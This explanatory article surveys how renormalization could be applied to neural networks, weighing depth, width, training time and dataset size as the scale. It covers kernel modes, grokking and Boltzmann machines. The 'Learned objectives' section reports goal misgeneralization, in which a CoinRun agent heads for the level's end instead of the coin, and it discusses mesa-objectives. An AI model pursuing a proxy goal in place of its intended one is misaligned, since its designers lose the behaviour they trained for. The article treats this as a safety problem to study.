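# Choosing the scale for renormalization in neural networks: depth, width, training time or data

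## Renormalization, relevance and learned objectives

Renormalization is a method from physics for describing one system at successively coarser scales. Physicists start with a detailed description, remove the finest detail, rescale what remains so that the old and new descriptions are comparable, and repeat, tracking how the parameters change. The method grew out of attempts in the 1940s to remove infinities from the quantum theory of electrons and light. In the 1960s and 1970s Leo Kadanoff and Kenneth Wilson turned it into a general explanation of how large-scale behaviour depends on small-scale rules, and why most of those rules have little effect on it. Physicists usually call the method the renormalization group, or RG.

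In physics, the problem supplies the scale for renormalization, with fine detail corresponding to short distances or high energies. Neural networks have no comparable scale, so researchers have used layer depth, layer width, training time or the amount of training data, and they disagree over which of these should count as a scale at all. The choice matters because renormalization sorts variables by whether they gain or lose importance as the description gets coarser, and a different scale can give a different sorting. AI safety researchers would like to know where the goal that a trained system ends up pursuing falls in that sorting.

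### Coarse-graining, rescaling and flow

In 1966, Kadanoff described a magnet as a square grid of atoms, each pointing up or down and tending to align with its neighbours. He divided the grid into blocks of two by two atoms and described each block by a single variable for its average direction. This step, called coarse-graining, leaves a quarter as many variables. The next step, rescaling, shrinks the picture until neighbouring blocks are as close together as neighbouring atoms were. The new grid obeys roughly the same kind of formula as the old one, but with a different alignment strength. Alignment strength is an example of a coupling, a parameter that sets the strength of one term in the description.

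*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two operations in general form. Coarse-graining removes the variables finer than a chosen resolution, and rescaling rewrites the rest so that the description still predicts the right large-scale measurements, called observables. The finest detail a description keeps is its cutoff. Physicists call the fine end of the scale the ultraviolet (UV) and the coarse end the infrared (IR).

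Repeating the step makes the couplings change, or flow. *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) gives a simple example. Each site of a triangular grid is filled at random with probability p, then every triangle of three sites is replaced by one site, which is filled if at least two of the three were. The new probability is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). Three steps from 0.6 give 0.648, 0.716 and 0.803, while repeated steps from 0.4 bring the value towards zero. A probability of 0.5 stays the same, so it is a fixed point, a description that coarse-graining and rescaling leave unchanged. Close to 0.5, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.5.

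A quantity that grows in this way is called relevant, one that shrinks is irrelevant, and one that does neither is marginal. An irrelevant variable in this technical sense may still matter a great deal to someone studying the fine detail. If two systems differ only in irrelevant ways, they flow to the same fixed point and look alike at large scales, which physicists call universality. For example, the special filling probability is about 0.593 on a square grid and 0.5 on a triangular grid, but the typical cluster size near that probability grows according to the same power law on both.

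### A worked example: adding random variables

The central limit theorem explains why sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. It is also a renormalization calculation, and one of the few in which every step is exact.

The couplings here are the cumulants of a probability distribution, which are numbers that describe its shape. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth measures how heavy its tails are compared with those of a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Every cumulant of a Gaussian after the second is zero. The rest follows from two properties of cumulants. When independent variables are added, their cumulants add, and dividing a variable by a number a divides its n-th cumulant by aⁿ.

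For two independent variables with the same distribution, coarse-graining keeps only their sum. This discards the information about how they differed and doubles every cumulant. Rescaling then divides the sum by √2. *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* shows that a full step of coarse-graining and rescaling multiplies the n-th cumulant by 2/(√2)ⁿ, or 2^(1 − n/2). The mean therefore grows by a factor of about 1.41 per step and is relevant. The variance is unchanged, so it is marginal. The third cumulant shrinks by the same factor of 1.41 and the fourth by 2, so both are irrelevant, and higher cumulants shrink even faster.

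Suppose the variable is a waiting time with an exponential distribution and a mean of one minute. Its first four cumulants are 1, 1, 2 and 6, so the distribution starts out very lopsided. After ten steps, which combine 1,024 waits, the mean has risen to 32 and the variance is still 1, while the third cumulant has fallen to about 0.06 and the fourth to about 0.006. The distribution is now very nearly a bell curve centred on 32. Dice or loaded coins would have ended up with the same shape, which is the most familiar example of universality.

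The fixed points are the Gaussians with mean zero, one for each value of the variance. In *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory*, Jona-Lasinio starts from such a Gaussian, disturbs it slightly and calculates how much each kind of disturbance grows or shrinks in one step. The factors are again 2^(1 − k/2). Physicists normally decide what is relevant this way, by looking at small deviations near a fixed point. Away from fixed points, the labels "relevant" and "irrelevant" are less sharp, and Greenspan and colleagues treat them there as a useful heuristic. The same caution applies to neural networks, where few people can identify the fixed point they have in mind.

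Predicting the coarse behaviour takes only a few numbers, but these must be accurate, because errors in relevant quantities grow with each step. An error of 0.01 in the mean of the original variable becomes 0.32 after ten steps, whereas the same error in the third cumulant shrinks to 0.0003.

### Dividing by 2 instead

Nothing in the coarse-graining forced the choice of √2. Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group*, study the same step with a free divisor a. Each step then multiplies the n-th cumulant by 2/aⁿ, and setting a to 2 changes the labels:

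| Cumulant | Dividing by √2 | Dividing by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | × 1.41, relevant | × 1, marginal |
| Variance | × 1, marginal | × 1/2, irrelevant |
| Third | × 0.71, irrelevant | × 1/4, irrelevant |
| Fourth | × 1/2, irrelevant | × 1/8, irrelevant |

Dividing the sum by 2 gives an ordinary average. After ten steps, the average waiting time still has a mean of one minute, but its variance has fallen to about a thousandth and the distribution is converging to a single value. Calvo and colleagues find that the variance goes to zero when the divisor is larger than √2 and grows without limit when it is smaller. Only a divisor of √2 gives a fixed point with finite, nonzero variance.

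The waiting times are the same in both columns. To find the long-run average, a reader should divide by 2 and can ignore the variance. Estimating how far a total is likely to stray from its expected value requires √2 instead, because dividing by 2 removes that spread. *Renormalization-group perspective on spontaneous stochasticity* (2026) makes the relation explicit by defining the average of m variables and then multiplying it by √m to recover the bell curve. Relevance therefore depends on the rescaling rule as well as on the system, so the claim that the variance is irrelevant is incomplete unless its author specifies the rule.

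For every divisor above 1, higher cumulants fade faster than lower ones, so their order never changes. The choice of divisor only changes where the line between relevant and irrelevant cumulants falls. Ratios are also less sensitive to this choice. For example, the mean divided by the standard deviation grows by a factor of 1.41 per step whatever the divisor.

The right divisor also depends on the system. For distributions with tails so heavy that their variance is infinite, Calvo and colleagues obtain other fixed points with other divisors. One is the Cauchy distribution, which is unchanged when two variables are added and the sum is divided by 2. The average of two such variables, or of a thousand, is therefore as spread out as a single one.

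Dependence between the variables can also change whether a disturbance is relevant. Jona-Lasinio studies a model magnet made of nested blocks, where a constant c between 1 and 2 sets how strongly large blocks interact. At the critical temperature, the fluctuations grow by more than √2 at each step, and the right divisor is 2/√c. Each step then multiplies a fourth-order disturbance of the Gaussian by 2/c². For c = 1.6 this factor is 0.78, so the disturbance is irrelevant, as it was for independent variables. For c = 1.3 the factor is 1.18, so the disturbance is relevant.

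### The parts of a neural network

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. The number of layers is the network's depth, and the number of sums in a layer is its width. The weights are the network's parameters, which start at random values and are adjusted during training in many small steps to reduce the error on examples from a dataset. Depth, width, the number of training steps and the size of the dataset are the four candidates for a scale axis, the quantity along which a renormalization orders detail and removes it.

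The strongest networks have far too many weights for anyone to follow one by one. Much of the theory follows a kernel instead, a measure of how similar two inputs are to the network. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives the most common one in three lines. Suppose a training step adjusts the weights to correct the output at one example, x′. How far does the output at another input, x, move as a side effect? The answer is proportional to

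K(x, x′) = Σᵢ (∂f(x)/∂θᵢ) (∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ),

where f is the network's output and the sum runs over all the parameters θᵢ. This is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the same weights influence both outputs in the same direction.

For a given training set, the kernel is a square table with one row and one column per example, and it can be split into patterns called modes. Each mode has an eigenvalue λ that sets how easily the network learns it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) gives the standard result that, with a squared-error loss and a fixed kernel, the error in a mode after training for a time t is e^(−ηλt) times its initial value, where η is the learning rate. The error in a mode with a tenth of the eigenvalue therefore takes ten times as long to shrink by the same factor. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi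 and Kahn, 2026) illustrates this by fitting a curve with polynomials. The low-degree polynomials have larger eigenvalues, so the fit uses them for the broad shape and the high-degree ones only for what is left over.

Easy modes may not be the ones the designer cares about. One dataset that Lim and colleagues used contains photographs of waterbirds and land birds, with 95% of the waterbirds in the training set shown in front of water. In a small image network, the modes with large eigenvalues responded to the background rather than the bird. The mathematical proof covers only linear networks and clustered data, but experiments on ResNet-18, a larger standard image network, suggested the same pattern.

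All this assumes that the kernel stays fixed, which is true only in the lazy regime. Lavie and colleagues explain that under the standard normalization, as the layers become infinitely wide, the parameters barely move from their random starting values, the kernel stays nearly fixed, and training reduces to a solvable problem. In the feature-learning regime, also called the rich regime, the kernel adapts to the task during training. The regime depends on the size of the initial weights and the learning rate as well as on width, so an infinitely wide network can be in either.

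Real networks often operate far from the lazy limit, and *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* states that learning through a fixed kernel "cannot be the crux of deep learning." This complicates renormalization, because the lazy regime supplies a fixed list of modes ordered by eigenvalue, while feature learning changes that list during training.

### Learned objectives

A learned objective is the goal a trained network's behaviour pursues, which may differ from the goal its designers trained it on. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example, an agent trained on the simple video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward when it reaches a coin. During training the coin always lay at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places,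 the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and mostly ignored the coin.

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent remains capable in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to optimize something other than the intended objective. To distinguish this from incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's movements, that it is pursuing some reward or that it is following a policy that wasn't optimized for any objective. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the first explanation fits better.

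The definition describes a behavioural objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this from a mesa-objective, a criterion that the network represents internally and uses to search among possible actions. A network can have a behavioural objective without any internal search. Even a bottle cap trivially has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, so a test like the one above is needed before it means much to say that a network has a goal.

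Misgeneralization in CoinRun stems from ambiguity. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not favour one over the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues found that removing some of the ambiguity, by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins throughout the level.

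### Why relevance would matter

Physicists can predict how ink spreads in water without knowing how each molecule moves. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) analyses a model of hopping particles in which only three combinations of the microscopic parameters continue to matter as time passes: the number of particles, their mean velocity and the diffusion constant. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013) argues that this is why prediction is possible when the microscopic parameters are so uncertain.

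If a learned objective were relevant in this sense, a few coarse quantities would be enough to predict it. In CoinRun, one might be the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. Developers could then forecast a system's goal from facts about its training, and two networks with quite different weights would have the same goal if those facts were the same for both. *Invariance before structure* (2026) calls this kind of simplification parameter-space compression, in which behaviour depends on only a few combinations of the parameters. The paper distinguishes it from state-space compression, in which a coarse summary of a system's state predicts its future better than the microscopic components do. Averaging the atoms of a magnet into blocks is state-space compression. Forecasting a goal requires parameter-space compression, which a scheme that simplifies a network's internal activity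 does not automatically provide.

If the objective were irrelevant, the coarse description would lose it. Two networks could then match on every coarse quantity and still have different objectives, and identifying a network's objective would require detailed study of its internal mechanisms. A proof of irrelevance would not by itself show that the objective can be safely ignored, because physics has dangerously irrelevant variables, which fade under coarse-graining but still determine some large-scale behaviour.

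There is some evidence that a few variables can be enough to predict which objects a trained network will seek. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents, each with 4.8 million parameters, to seek objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, in one or two stages. They then recorded which of two objects each agent went for. To predict these choices, they simulated how ten hidden variables would change over each agent's training history, though eight would have worked as well. The model did better than all the alternatives they tried, including one that used only the last training stage. When they fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the choices of agents trained in two.

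The setting suits such a model because it has one type of network, simple mazes, and objects whose appeal is roughly the sum of the appeal of their colour and shape. Brown and Young also chose their variables to match the objects' features and fitted the model to behaviour, without coarse-graining the networks. Ten numbers can therefore predict a goal in this setting, but nobody can ask whether they are relevant variables in the renormalization sense until they have picked a scale.

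## What a scale axis has to supply

Kadanoff could tell from his magnet's lattice which atoms to average together and by what factor to rescale lengths afterwards. Anyone renormalizing a neural network has to choose both the grouping and the rescaling, and a proposal that omits either cannot establish what is relevant.

Greenspan and colleagues list three inputs for such a scheme: a set of features, a notion of scale with a cutoff, and observables with a tolerance for error. Adding the two operations of a renormalization step gives a checklist of five items:

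1. Variables to remove, such as neurons, weights or kernel modes.
2. An ordering of these variables from fine to coarse.
3. A map that removes the finest of them and leaves a description of the same kind.
4. A rescaling rule that makes the new description comparable with the old one.
5. Observables that the coarser description must still predict, with an error budget that states how far off the predictions may be.

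The observables also determine when to stop coarse-graining the network. Greenspan and colleagues expect that continuing indefinitely would leave only meaningless noise, so they end the flow at the scale where someone measures the behaviour of interest. The result should be a smaller set of features, ranked by their effect on that behaviour, and a bound on how much the discarded features could change it.

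### A scheme that fills in the checklist

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, work through the whole procedure for wide networks slightly outside the lazy regime. Their variables are the kernel modes, numbered in order of decreasing eigenvalue from k = 1, with the smallest eigenvalues at the fine end of the scale. To coarse-grain, they average over a thin band of modes just below the cutoff, which changes the couplings of the modes that remain. They then multiply every mode number by the same factor, which returns the highest remaining mode to the original cutoff. The main observable is the network's error as a function of the number of training examples.

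This rescaling works because Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel assume that the eigenvalues follow a power law, with λ proportional to k^(−1−α). If α is 1, doubling every mode number divides every eigenvalue by 4, and a constant multiplier on the network's output can absorb that change. Most other spectra would change shape, which no constant multiplier could correct. They choose the multiplier that keeps the kernel's term in the equations at its original size, just as the factor of √2 in the central limit theorem keeps the variance fixed.

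Researchers leave out rescaling more often than any other item. According to Peraza Coppola and colleagues, earlier schemes for trained networks remove variables without rescaling the rest. This omission is serious because the choice of divisor alone changed the variance of a sum from marginal to irrelevant. Greenspan and colleagues explain that the gap is hard to fill because the quantities in a network have no units. In physics, rescaling restores the units of measurement, but a rule for networks must rest on other principles, which they call "currently unknown".

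### Locality

Most forces in physics are short-ranged, so each part of a system interacts mainly with its neighbours. Because of this property, called locality, a physicist can average neighbouring atoms in a magnet into blocks, and the blocks also interact mainly with their neighbours. Details inside a block then affect distant parts of the magnet only through the block's average, so the physicist can safely discard them.

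Even a magnet can lose locality under the wrong map. Greenspan and colleagues give the example of deleting some of the atoms in a two-dimensional grid instead of averaging them. The remaining atoms still have an exact description, but it contains long-range interactions, and cutting these off makes the predictions inexact. Locality also depends on the choice of variables. For the same magnet at its critical temperature, one known smoothing step is local in one set of variables but non-local when expressed in terms of atoms pointing up and down.

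The neurons in a standard layer have no inherent neighbours, because swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves the network's output unchanged. Researchers can take a notion of distance from elsewhere, for example from neighbouring pixels in an image, neighbouring words in a text, or pairs of inputs with high kernel similarity. These choices give different distances, since two photographs may have high kernel similarity and still differ in almost every pixel.

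Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, construct a distance between neurons from the training loss. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons to add numbers modulo 97. Networks show grokking on this task: they memorize the training examples first and later, quite suddenly, start to answer new ones correctly. Chen, Wang and colleagues calculated a coupling between every two neurons that is large when both respond to the same examples and have similar effects on the output. They arranged the neurons in a line that tends to put strongly coupled ones together, then merged adjacent pairs into 250 blocks.

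The line captures some structure. The closest 2.5% of pairs have an average coupling 2.1 times that of the most distant 2.5%, whereas a random line shows no such difference. But the locality is weak compared with that of a magnet with short-range forces, where atoms at opposite ends do not interact directly.

To see how the couplings flow, Chen and colleagues compared the average coupling between nearest neighbours and between next-nearest neighbours before and after merging. They did this for 65 combinations of training time and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Near the grokking transition, deviations grew by factors of 1.57 and 1.62 per merge along two independent directions, so both are relevant. From these factors they derived five exponents that describe the transition, and direct measurements agreed with all five to within 10%.

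The result depends on the rescaling rule. Chen and colleagues represent each block by the mean of its two neurons, which is their sum divided by 2. Dividing by √2 instead would halve every coupling between blocks and reduce the growth factors to about 0.79 and 0.81, making both directions irrelevant. The agreement with direct measurements is a reason to prefer the mean, but not a decisive one, because Chen and colleagues fitted three of the exponents over three different ranges of training time, and other ranges might have given other values.

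Kernel modes avoid the problem of arranging neurons, but they also have a locality problem. In the theory of Peraza Coppola and colleagues, the main correction to the infinitely wide network couples every mode to every other, so it has a range of growth rates under renormalization instead of a single one. They can still call the correction relevant if all of these rates are positive.

### Scales and settings

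Greenspan and colleagues classify width, dataset size and learning rate as control parameters rather than scales, even though networks often change smoothly as one of them increases. In their classification, these parameters help determine whether a network ends up in, say, the lazy or the feature-learning regime, but they are not directions for coarse-graining. Temperature has the same role in a magnet. Heating a magnet can destroy its magnetization, but a physicist cannot work out from the temperature which atoms to average.

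If networks have a single natural scale, Greenspan and colleagues expect it to combine several orderings that researchers can already measure. Their candidates include kernel eigenvalues, the granularity of text, and some summary of how representations change across layers, which keeps depth on the list in a modified form. *Renormalization Redux*, an earlier blog post by members of the same group, allowed for at least three scales of interest (width, depth and a characteristic scale of the data). It left open how these scales are related, since effects that are small in a wide network may become important as its depth increases.

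Some experimental evidence supports using kernel eigenvalues as the scale. *PIRAMID*, a 2026 progress report from Principles of Intelligence, where several of these researchers work, describes tests on small networks trained to do modular addition. The modes with the largest eigenvalues lined up with the wave-like features that the networks are known to use for the task. Removing the corresponding directions from the weights reduced accuracy far more than removing an equal number of random directions. In a language model with 270 million parameters, the modes also matched grammatical features better than a standard analysis of the model's activations did. Ordering modes by eigenvalue therefore puts important features at the coarse end, at least where researchers already know what to look for.

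The case for data as a scale is that more data resolves finer differences between possible explanations. A hundred tosses cannot reliably distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 52% of the time, but 10,000 tosses almost always can. Berman, Klinger and Stapleton (2023), in *Bayesian Renormalization*, measure this resolution with Fisher information, which is large for a parameter if small changes to it noticeably alter a model's predictions. They argue that Fisher information can define a scale in problems that have no physical one. *The Inverse of Exact Renormalization Group Flows as Statistical Inference* (2022) also connects Fisher information to scale, giving it the role that correlations between two points have in setting the energy scale of a physical theory.

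The amount of data can serve as the scale when someone updates a model one example at a time. Each example changes the estimated parameters slightly, and the equation for this change has the form of a renormalization flow run in reverse. In their review of this work, Greenspan and colleagues write that "the main scale on which all learning depends is data quantity". This is hard to reconcile with their classification of dataset size as a control parameter. Berman and Stapleton co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement is within the 2026 agenda.

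Peraza Coppola and colleagues take neither side, because they say the field lacks a precise notion of scale for data or models, let alone a canonical one, and nobody has settled how coarse-graining should work without it. But their scheme suggests a way to reconcile the two positions. The eigenvalues define the axis by ordering the modes, and the number of training examples determines where on that axis the flow stops, because a network can learn only modes whose eigenvalues are large enough for the data it has. If α is 1, four times as much data doubles the number of learnable modes.

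A useful test of a scale is whether it determines which variable to remove next. Dataset size passes if a kernel or the Fisher information has already ranked the variables, but not if we know only that one network saw twice as many examples as another. Width fails more clearly, because going from 1,000 neurons to 500 does not specify which neurons to drop or how to merge them. Learning rate also fails, because it does not indicate any set of variables to choose from.

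Control parameters can still be important. A magnet's temperature is a control parameter, and a small deviation from the critical temperature grows with every coarse-graining step. Chen and colleagues treat training time as the counterpart of temperature and weight decay as the counterpart of a magnetic field, and they match both to directions that grow under coarse-graining. Their scale is distance along the line of neurons, so training time is a relevant control parameter in their scheme, whereas other researchers use it as the scale.

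The quantity chosen as the scale also affects what counts as detail. Brill, a researcher at Principles of Intelligence, considers data made up of clusters of different sizes. A small network with unlimited data would learn the most important clusters and miss the rare ones. A network with unlimited capacity but little data would learn the whole distribution roughly and miss fine details everywhere. An entire rare cluster is therefore fine detail for the first network, while the second may learn its broad outline.

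### One network or a family of networks

Some of the dispute over control parameters comes from mixing up two kinds of flow. In a flow within one network, the description of that network gets coarser. For example, an analyst might keep the top 1,000 kernel modes of a trained network, then the top 100, then the top 10, and get a rougher approximation to the same function each time. In a flow across a family of networks, each point is a different network with its own width, depth and initial weights, and the aim is to find which differences between the networks stop mattering.

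Greenspan and colleagues describe the lazy regime as one that a family of networks with various settings reaches, much as different magnets flow to the same fixed point. Width makes sense as an axis here because it orders the networks in this family, although it doesn't order anything within a single network. The objection to width is therefore strongest when the goal is to simplify a particular network.

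An auditor with one finished system needs a flow within that network, to learn which of its parts are safe to ignore. A developer planning a larger system wants to know whether results from a small one will carry over, which is a question about a family of networks. The two questions can be connected. Peraza Coppola and colleagues propose that a network trained on little data and one trained on a lot can lie on the same renormalization trajectory, and so have statistically similar properties. If they are right, a developer could tune settings on the network trained on less data and transfer them to the other.

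### Describing a network or interpreting it

In March 2025 Lauren Greenspan published a roadmap, developed with Dmitry Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira, for applying renormalization to AI safety. It distinguishes implicit renormalization, which describes how a network organizes information by itself, from explicit renormalization, which an analyst imposes on the network to interpret it. The aim was to develop both and find out when they agree.

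Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are the clearest implicit case that Greenspan and colleagues discuss. The noise level is the scale. Heavy noise leaves only the broad composition of a picture visible, and textures and edges emerge as the network removes the noise. The designers fix the sequence of noise levels, but the network learns how to represent the image at each one.

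Greenspan and colleagues' main example of an explicit cutoff is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Enlarging the dictionary can split a feature for "scientist" into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Because the analyst chose the dictionary's size, this apparent gain in resolution may not match how the network divides up scientists. Greenspan and colleagues therefore want an explicit cutoff to be no finer than the implicit one, which is set by the distinctions the network has learned. Chen and colleagues' merging of neurons is explicit too, since the network itself never merges them.

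The 2026 agenda turned the roadmap into two research goals. One is a toy model of renormalization, probably using artificial data with a known hierarchy, to test theories of how networks organize detail. The other is a general tool that extracts features from real networks at an adjustable scale. Together they should eventually support a guarantee that changing only the discarded features, with the coarse ones held fixed, cannot alter a chosen safety-related behaviour by more than a stated amount. The roadmap left open whether a notion such as deception would appear among a network's own features at any scale.

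The group has since set up a research division to continue this work, without settling on a scale. *Introducing PIRAMID* (Principles of Intelligence, July 2026) states the working assumption that relevant structure "does not live at one fixed level of description".

### Which end is fine?

Researchers who agree on an axis may still disagree about its direction. The 2025 roadmap placed a simple initial description of the data at the coarse end (IR) and described training as a flow towards the fine end (UV), which adds structure that helps the network handle new inputs. Brill, later a co-author of the 2026 agenda, asked whether this was backwards. A network compresses a detailed input into a simple output such as a label. It can handle unfamiliar inputs because it discards details irrelevant to the answer, and discarding detail is a flow from fine to coarse.

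Greenspan replied that networks have several analogues of energy, each with its own fine and coarse ends. During training, a network starts with a simplified description and adds finer structure. She agreed that during inference, when the trained network processes an input, each layer can be seen as a coarser description than the one before.

So the two were largely describing different axes, Brill depth and the roadmap training time. But Greenspan added that inference can be viewed as refinement, with later layers picking out finer or more abstract features. On that view, choosing depth as the axis does not fix its direction. A researcher also has to specify whether "detail" means pixels or the concepts the network extracts from them.

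The direction affects every claim about relevance. A coupling that grows by a factor of 1.5 per step towards the coarse end shrinks to two thirds of its size per step towards the fine end, so a relevant coupling becomes irrelevant when the direction is reversed, and vice versa. Peraza Coppola and colleagues use both directions. Their correction to the infinitely wide network grows towards the coarse end, and for the same reason its effect fades as the amount of data increases. The labels also differ between papers. Greenspan and colleagues point out that one line of work places the learnable modes at the coarse end, while Berman and colleagues place a random network with unlearnable modes there.

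Reversing a flow also requires new information, because the coarse description doesn't contain the discarded detail. Training can run from coarse to fine because the data supplies the missing detail.

The table applies the checklist to the four candidates, using typical choices for each. None of the candidates comes with an error budget, so the user has to set one.

| | Depth | Width | Training time | Dataset size |
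|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables to remove | Activity in earlier layers | Neurons | Modes learned late | Modes or parameters too fine for the data |
| Ordering | Layer number | None within a layer | Learning speed | Eigenvalue or Fisher information |
| Removal map | Averaging over earlier layers | None without an added geometry | Stopping earlier | Averaging over unresolved modes |
| Rescaling rule | Size of initial weights | Initial weights proportional to 1/√width | Unsettled | Renumbering modes, given a power law |
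| Observables | Similarity of responses to different inputs | Spread of outputs over random starts | Error during training | Error on new data |

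## Depth: each layer as a coarse-graining step

An image network trained to recognize cats typically responds to edges in its early layers, to fur and whiskers in later ones, and to whole faces near the end. This makes depth the most intuitive choice of scale, with pixels at the fine end, the label "cat" at the coarse end, and each layer as one step between them. Work from 2014 made this idea precise for trained networks of a type now rarely used. Later work did the same for modern layers, but mostly in untrained networks.

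### Boltzmann machines and block spins

In *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, Mehta and Schwab (2014) studied restricted Boltzmann machines, which learn to imitate an unlabeled dataset. Each machine has a layer of binary visible units v, which hold the data (black and white pixels, for example), and a layer of binary hidden units h. The weights between the layers define an energy E(v, h), and the probability of a joint configuration is proportional to e^(−E). Training adjusts the weights until the visible units follow the distribution of the data as closely as possible. To build a deep network, a researcher trains one machine, uses its hidden units as the data for a second, and repeats.

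On the physics side, Mehta and Schwab used a scheme that Kadanoff developed after his block picture, called variational renormalization. It has four steps:

1. Write the probability of a detailed configuration v as proportional to e^(−H(v)). For a magnet, H is the energy divided by the temperature.
2. Introduce a smaller set of coarse variables h, and link them to v through a function T(v, h) with adjustable parameters.
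3. Sum over v to obtain the coarse description H′, where e^(−H′(h)) = Σᵥ e^(T(v, h) − H(v)).
4. Adjust the parameters so that the free energy, a single number calculated from the sum of e^(−H) over all configurations, changes as little as possible.

Mehta and Schwab connect the two by setting T(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h). H(v) then cancels in step 3, leaving Σᵥ e^(−E(v, h)). Once normalized, this sum is the probability that the Boltzmann machine assigns to the hidden configuration h, so the hidden layer follows exactly the distribution that Kadanoff's scheme gives for the coarse variables.

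This cancellation works for any weights, including untrained ones. Training matters for the trace condition, a further requirement that Σₕ e^(T(v, h)) equal 1 for every v. If it holds, e^T is the probability of h given v, and the machine reproduces the data perfectly. In practice it holds only approximately, and Mehta and Schwab point out that physicists approximate it by minimizing the change in free energy, whereas machine learning researchers minimize the mismatch between the machine's distribution and the data's.

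Mehta and Schwab's first example is a chain of atoms in which neighbours tend to align with strength J. Removing every other atom gives a new chain with strength J′, where tanh J′ = (tanh J)². Starting from J = 1, four steps give 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01, so the coupling is irrelevant and the chain looks disordered at large scales. They drew a deep network whose layers carry out these steps, but chose its weights by hand. They also acknowledged that the network contains no information about the half of the atoms that don't connect to the hidden layer.

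In the second example, Mehta and Schwab trained a network on simulated snapshots of a magnet with 40 × 40 atoms, slightly above the temperature at which it loses its magnetization. The layers had 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units. After training, each hidden unit was connected mainly to a compact patch of atoms, and the patches grew from layer to layer, as in Kadanoff's block picture. The network had no built-in information about which atoms were neighbours. Training included a penalty that pushed most weights to zero, which favours connections to few atoms but doesn't require those atoms to be adjacent. Mehta and Schwab did not measure how the couplings changed between layers, so the experiment demonstrates the blocking but not a renormalization flow.

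### Which variables the hidden units keep

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, objected that renormalization has little to do with finding patterns in unlabelled data. They considered it closer to supervised learning, because a physicist decides in advance to predict large-scale behaviour and keeps whatever helps with that. For example, someone who knows the position and momentum of every particle in a liquid needs little more than its temperature to predict whether Alice will burn her finger in it. Without that question, there is no particular reason to keep the temperature.

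They illustrate this with a toy model of images. One term in the formula for an image's probability measures overall brightness, the next measures how fast brightness changes from place to place, and further terms involve higher derivatives. Averaging and rescaling 2 × 2 blocks of pixels multiplies the coefficients of the first three terms by 4, 1 and 1/4. A classifier that needs only coarse features can ignore the third and later terms. But if the classes differ in texture, this coarse-graining discards the information needed to tell them apart.

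Lin and Tegmark also constructed a counterexample to the mapping, a transformation that preserves the free energy but fails to recover the original distribution. Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on “Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?”*, agreed that preserving the free energy is not enough. Their mapping relies on the stronger trace condition, which the counterexample violates. They attributed part of the confusion to a typo in their 2014 paper that presented the two conditions as equivalent.

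Schwab and Mehta's reply successfully defends the algebra, but they chose not to address the critics' other claims about renormalization. The trace condition doesn't guarantee that the hidden units keep anything useful. If a Boltzmann machine also had connections among its visible units, those connections could reproduce the data by themselves while the hidden units flipped at random. The trace condition would then hold exactly, even though the hidden layer contained no information about the data. A restricted machine has no such connections, so its hidden units must carry the correlations in the data. But when there are too few hidden units to carry all the correlations, the mapping doesn't give priority to the large-scale ones.

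Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, found a case where this goes wrong. They used a model in which dominoes cover a grid so that every site belongs to exactly one domino. Its large-scale behaviour depends on a quantity resembling an electric field, which corresponds to staggered arrangements of dominoes over a wide area. They added pairs of spins to this model. The two spins in each pair nearly always matched but had no connection to the dominoes or to other pairs, so they were purely short-range noise.

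A standard restricted Boltzmann machine with few hidden units learned the spin pairs. This is a sensible way to imitate the data, because the pairs look the same in every sample while the dominoes vary. But it fails as a renormalization step, because it discards all the dominoes at once. With enough hidden units to cover the pairs, the machine also learned arrangements of dominoes, but mostly ones in which the field is zero.

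Koch-Janusz and Ringel then changed the training objective so that the hidden units maximize the mutual information between a block and its distant surroundings. Mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A buffer zone between the two excludes purely local correlations. The hidden units then tracked the field rather than the spin pairs. On the ordinary magnet, the network learned Kadanoff's average over 2 × 2 blocks. Repeating the step located the critical temperature to within 1% and gave 1.0 ± 0.15 for an exponent whose exact value is 1.

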